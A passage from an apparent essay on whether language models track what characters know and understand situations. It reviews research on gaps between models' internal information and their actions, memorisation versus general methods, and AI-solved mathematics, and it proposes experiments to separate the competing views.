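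Kreinin's bonus gives people a reason to try harder without telling them the answer. The nearest equivalent for a model is to allow more reasoning, or add a reminder that contains no new facts, and see whether it makes fewer errors. As described earlier, extra reasoning nearly stopped Claude Sonnet 5.5 from leaking foreign speech, and a reminder improved scores on Yang and colleagues' tests. However, extra reasoning barely helped GPT-5 on their next-action questions. By this standard, some failures happen because the model doesn't use an ability it has, while others may happen because it lacks the ability.

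*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that the distinction between knowing something and being able to use it doesn't apply to models. People struggle with sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", usually explained by limited working memory rather than ignorance of grammar. The paper argues that there is no reason to think more time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences. That may be true of grammar, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's improvement shows that more time or memory can help a model track what a character knows.

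Researchers can also excuse any failure by claiming that the model had the ability but didn't use it. To guard against this, a researcher should specify in advance what they think prevented the model from using the ability, remove that obstacle without giving away the answer, and check that the error disappears.

### Information that does not reach the action

Several recent studies support the view that models often have the information they need but fail to act on it. *Structured but Silent* (2026) summarises earlier work in which a model's internal states distinguished true statements from false ones even when its answers did not. In Zhang's second experiment, net use of forbidden facts was still 64 points when the model had correctly stated what the character could perceive or understand.

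Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to measure the gap directly. They had GPT-OSS-20B move through a small map made of text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. It could see the whole map at every step. The researchers used probes to estimate which position its activations represented, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They then compared the move it made, a, with the best move available given the decoded position:

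R = max over moves a′ of E[value after a′] − E[value after a]

Suppose the activations give an 80 per cent probability to one square and 20 per cent to another. Moving right is worth 1 from the first square and 0 from the second, while moving up is worth 0 from the first and 1 from the second. Moving right therefore has an expected value of 0.8 and moving up 0.2, so a model that moves up has a gap of 0.6.

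Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to move at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned. The decoded position became less precise during the reasoning, so a more precise representation of its position doesn't explain why the model's moves improved. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and still chose to go that way.

The gap depends on the inferred values, which predicted only 29 per cent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in inferring what the model preferred. The collisions with walls don't have this problem, because walking into a wall achieves nothing whatever the model prefers, but three examples can't show how common the error is.

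*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a larger gap in medicine. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B had a 98.2 per cent chance of ranking a randomly chosen dangerous case above a randomly chosen harmless one, while the model's written answers caught only 45.1 per cent of the dangers. The paper calls this a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does, but the two figures measure different things. A model could rank cases very well and still report few dangers if it requires strong evidence before reporting one.

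*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered "yes" every time it was asked whether an item was valid, so it seemed unable to tell valid items from invalid ones. But its preference for "yes" over "no" was usually stronger for the valid items. Requiring a stronger preference before counting an answer as "yes" raised its accuracy to 81 per cent, without any probe. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised it to 82 per cent.

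A model might be less likely to write "Theo" when the characters have never met, but still write it in most such scenes. It would be wrong to say that the model ignored the fact that they had never met, because that information did affect the line, though less than other influences did.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) defines the gap more broadly, as any case where an accurate estimate is readily available but the action doesn't make full use of it. This covers both information that is outweighed and information that never reaches the decision. A stronger preference for the right answer would help in the first case, but in the second the information has to reach the point where the model chooses its words.

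### Why right answers are not enough

Correct output doesn't by itself show that a model tracks the situation. As with the argument from error, the problem is the first premise, which here is that only a system that tracked the situation would get this right. But a model could leave Theo's name out of Mara's line purely by habit. The taxi models gave nearly perfect directions until a detour showed that their map was faulty.

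In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation without understanding it, by looking up every reply in an enormous table. A real model can't work this way. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences of 50 words, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these are gibberish, but a model is still given far too many new passages to have memorised a reply to each. It could still, however, rely on a large collection of shortcuts that work for most passages.

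Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which one small model went from memorising to using a general method. Researchers trained it on addition that wraps around after 112, as hours do on a clock, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. It soon got every training example right while still failing on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the new sums right. The researchers found that it had learned to represent numbers as angles and add them by rotation.

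The model answered the training sums perfectly both before and after this change, so those answers couldn't show which method it was using. The new sums revealed the difference, as did switching off parts of the network. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success can't show whether a model relies on a unifying principle or many shortcuts. That is true if the tests resemble the training data, but success on carefully chosen new cases can rule out many of the shortcuts.

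A model's method has to be general, but it doesn't have to be one that people use. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks an ability because it works differently from a person. Few people add by rotating angles, as the model does, but the method is general. Similarly, a model could follow a story by searching back through the text whenever it needs a fact, and this could be as reliable as keeping a running mental picture.

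### What understanding would require

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding, each supported by different evidence inside a model. Conceptual understanding means recognising the same thing under different descriptions, such as "Theo" and "he". Understanding the state of the world means connecting such things into facts and updating those facts, for example recording that Theo and Mara have just met. Principled understanding means having a rule that covers many cases, for example that people don't know a stranger's name until they learn it somehow. A model could have all three and still write Mara's line if it didn't apply the rule to these two strangers.

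According to *AI and World Models* (2026), speakers in a dialogue rely on common ground, the things they take each other to know. Theo's name is not yet part of his common ground with Mara, although the narrator and the reader share it. The paper argues that language models have no common ground because they have no world model, and it cites their invented facts as evidence. This repeats the argument from error and relies on the same weak premise.

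*Language Models Model Language* (2025) rejects the demand for something deeper than language. It argues that models are imperfect because they *only* model language, not because they model it badly. On this view, "Thank you, Theo" succeeds as language because it is grammatical and idiomatic, and its error is not linguistic. That describes the line fairly, but it leaves open how much of the world a system must represent to predict language well.

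*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) argues that even a perfect world model would fall short of understanding. It borrows an example from Douglas Hofstadter, in which a huge arrangement of dominoes works as a computer that tests whether a number is prime. When it tests 641, one particular domino never falls. A system that tracks every domino can explain this by the fact that the domino's neighbours never fell either. But the better explanation is that 641 is prime, which isn't in any list of standing and fallen dominoes.

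One could add "641 is prime" to the world model as another state. Gupta and Pruthi reply that if a world model can include any abstract idea, it becomes hard to test the claim that understanding consists of having a world model. They argue only that a world model isn't enough for understanding, not that AI can't understand.

Their argument sets a stricter standard than a model must meet to get Mara's line right. To leave out the name, a model only has to track what she has heard and use that to decide what she says. It doesn't have to understand why a stranger who knew Theo's name would frighten him, or why a thriller writer might want that. A model could therefore pass every test of tracking without settling the debate about understanding, and failing to track one scene doesn't show that it understands nothing.

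### What the mathematics shows

In 2026, AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they can only rearrange familiar phrases. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) discusses ten problems that OpenAI had solved by early August, including a question in Ramsey theory that Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see answered in his lifetime. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how 10,000 AI agents then found that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up".

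The models couldn't have copied these proofs, because nobody had written them before. When a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from the rules, fluent wording can't hide a gap. The proofs may recombine known techniques, as most human proofs do, but long proofs allow so many combinations that finding one that works requires sensitivity to what the symbols mean for the problem, or at least to structure well below the surface of the text.

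Proofs even require something like keeping track of who knows what. A mathematician may assume that a number is even in one part of a proof and odd in another, and must not use the first assumption in the second part. Similarly, a writer must not have Mara say things that only the narrator knows. But Lean keeps a list of the assumptions available at each step and rejects a proof that uses any other. The platform scene has no such list, and no program rejects a line in which Mara says something she couldn't know.

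A checker also lets a model succeed even when most of its attempts fail. If one attempt in 1,000 produces a valid proof, 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly produce at least one, and the checker will find it. In a novel, every line has to be right, and a model that gets each line right 99.9 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of writing 1,000 lines without an error. So the same model could solve a famous problem but still write a story in which a character uses a name she has never heard.

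Marcus makes a similar distinction in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (May 2026), where he quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport's warning against generalising from mathematics and coding to other uses. After OpenAI released a much larger set of results in October, he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the system could be a step towards general intelligence or could have "no generality whatsoever" outside fields where answers can be checked. The second possibility now looks too strong for leading models as a group, because GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rarely let characters repeat hidden facts in Zhang's scenes, though nobody has shown that training in mathematics is the reason.

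Gowers thought models had limits within mathematics too. He argued that if they were better than all humans at every aspect of the subject, they would already have produced a huge number of results, because they work so fast. October's release weakens that argument, and he had expected his observations to become outdated quickly.

Mathematicians also distinguish between whether a proof is correct and whether people understand it. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used language models to prove that solutions to the Euler equations, a frictionless version of Navier–Stokes, can blow up. According to Scientific American, the proof checker Lean confirmed the proof, but Buckmaster said the models' English explanation was barely readable. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports that several leading mathematicians value understanding as well as correctness.

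Gupta and Pruthi quote Henri Poincaré, who wrote that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in the order they do. Checking the steps doesn't require knowing this. Finding a new proof requires choosing which steps to try, which is closer to what Poincaré described. A model that explains its proof poorly may just be bad at explaining, so the poor explanation doesn't prove that it chose the steps without a reason.

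### Observations that would separate the views

The competing views predict different results in four kinds of experiment:

| Experiment | Only surface patterns | Many partial models | A record that is not always used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one fact and leave the other cues alone | The answer rarely changes | The answer changes in some types of scene | The answer often changes |
| Edit the model's internal record of that fact | There is no such record to edit | The edit works only in some types of scene | The edit works when the record is in use |
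| Vary the details of a question that needs one skill | Failures follow misleading cues | Failures cluster by format or topic | Failures scatter across questions |
| Give a reminder that adds no facts | Little changes, or every answer shifts the same way | The reminder helps if it triggers a suitable partial model | The reminder helps a great deal |

The first experiment is a paired test like those in CORE-100. It works best with scenes unlike those in the training data, because a model could learn the right answers to both versions of a well-known example.

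Edits are the most direct test of whether a model uses a piece of information, but only a successful edit is easy to interpret. Okcu and colleagues found that changing a model's activations during reasoning gave them little control over its next move. When they transplanted the written reasoning from another decision, the model's move usually followed the transplanted text. The activation edits may have failed because the model wasn't using the information they changed, because it kept another copy elsewhere, or because it could recover the information from the text.

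The scattered failures in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that leading models rarely lack a whole skill. But they don't show that a model has one general ability that it sometimes fails to apply, because a collection of shortcuts that doesn't cover every case would also produce scattered failures.

Asking the model what Mara knows can help tell these explanations apart. The question should be enough to correct her line if the model has worked out that she doesn't know Theo's name, but should help much less if none of the model's shortcuts covers the scene. The test also needs the paired scene in which Theo has introduced himself, because the question might only make the model avoid names.
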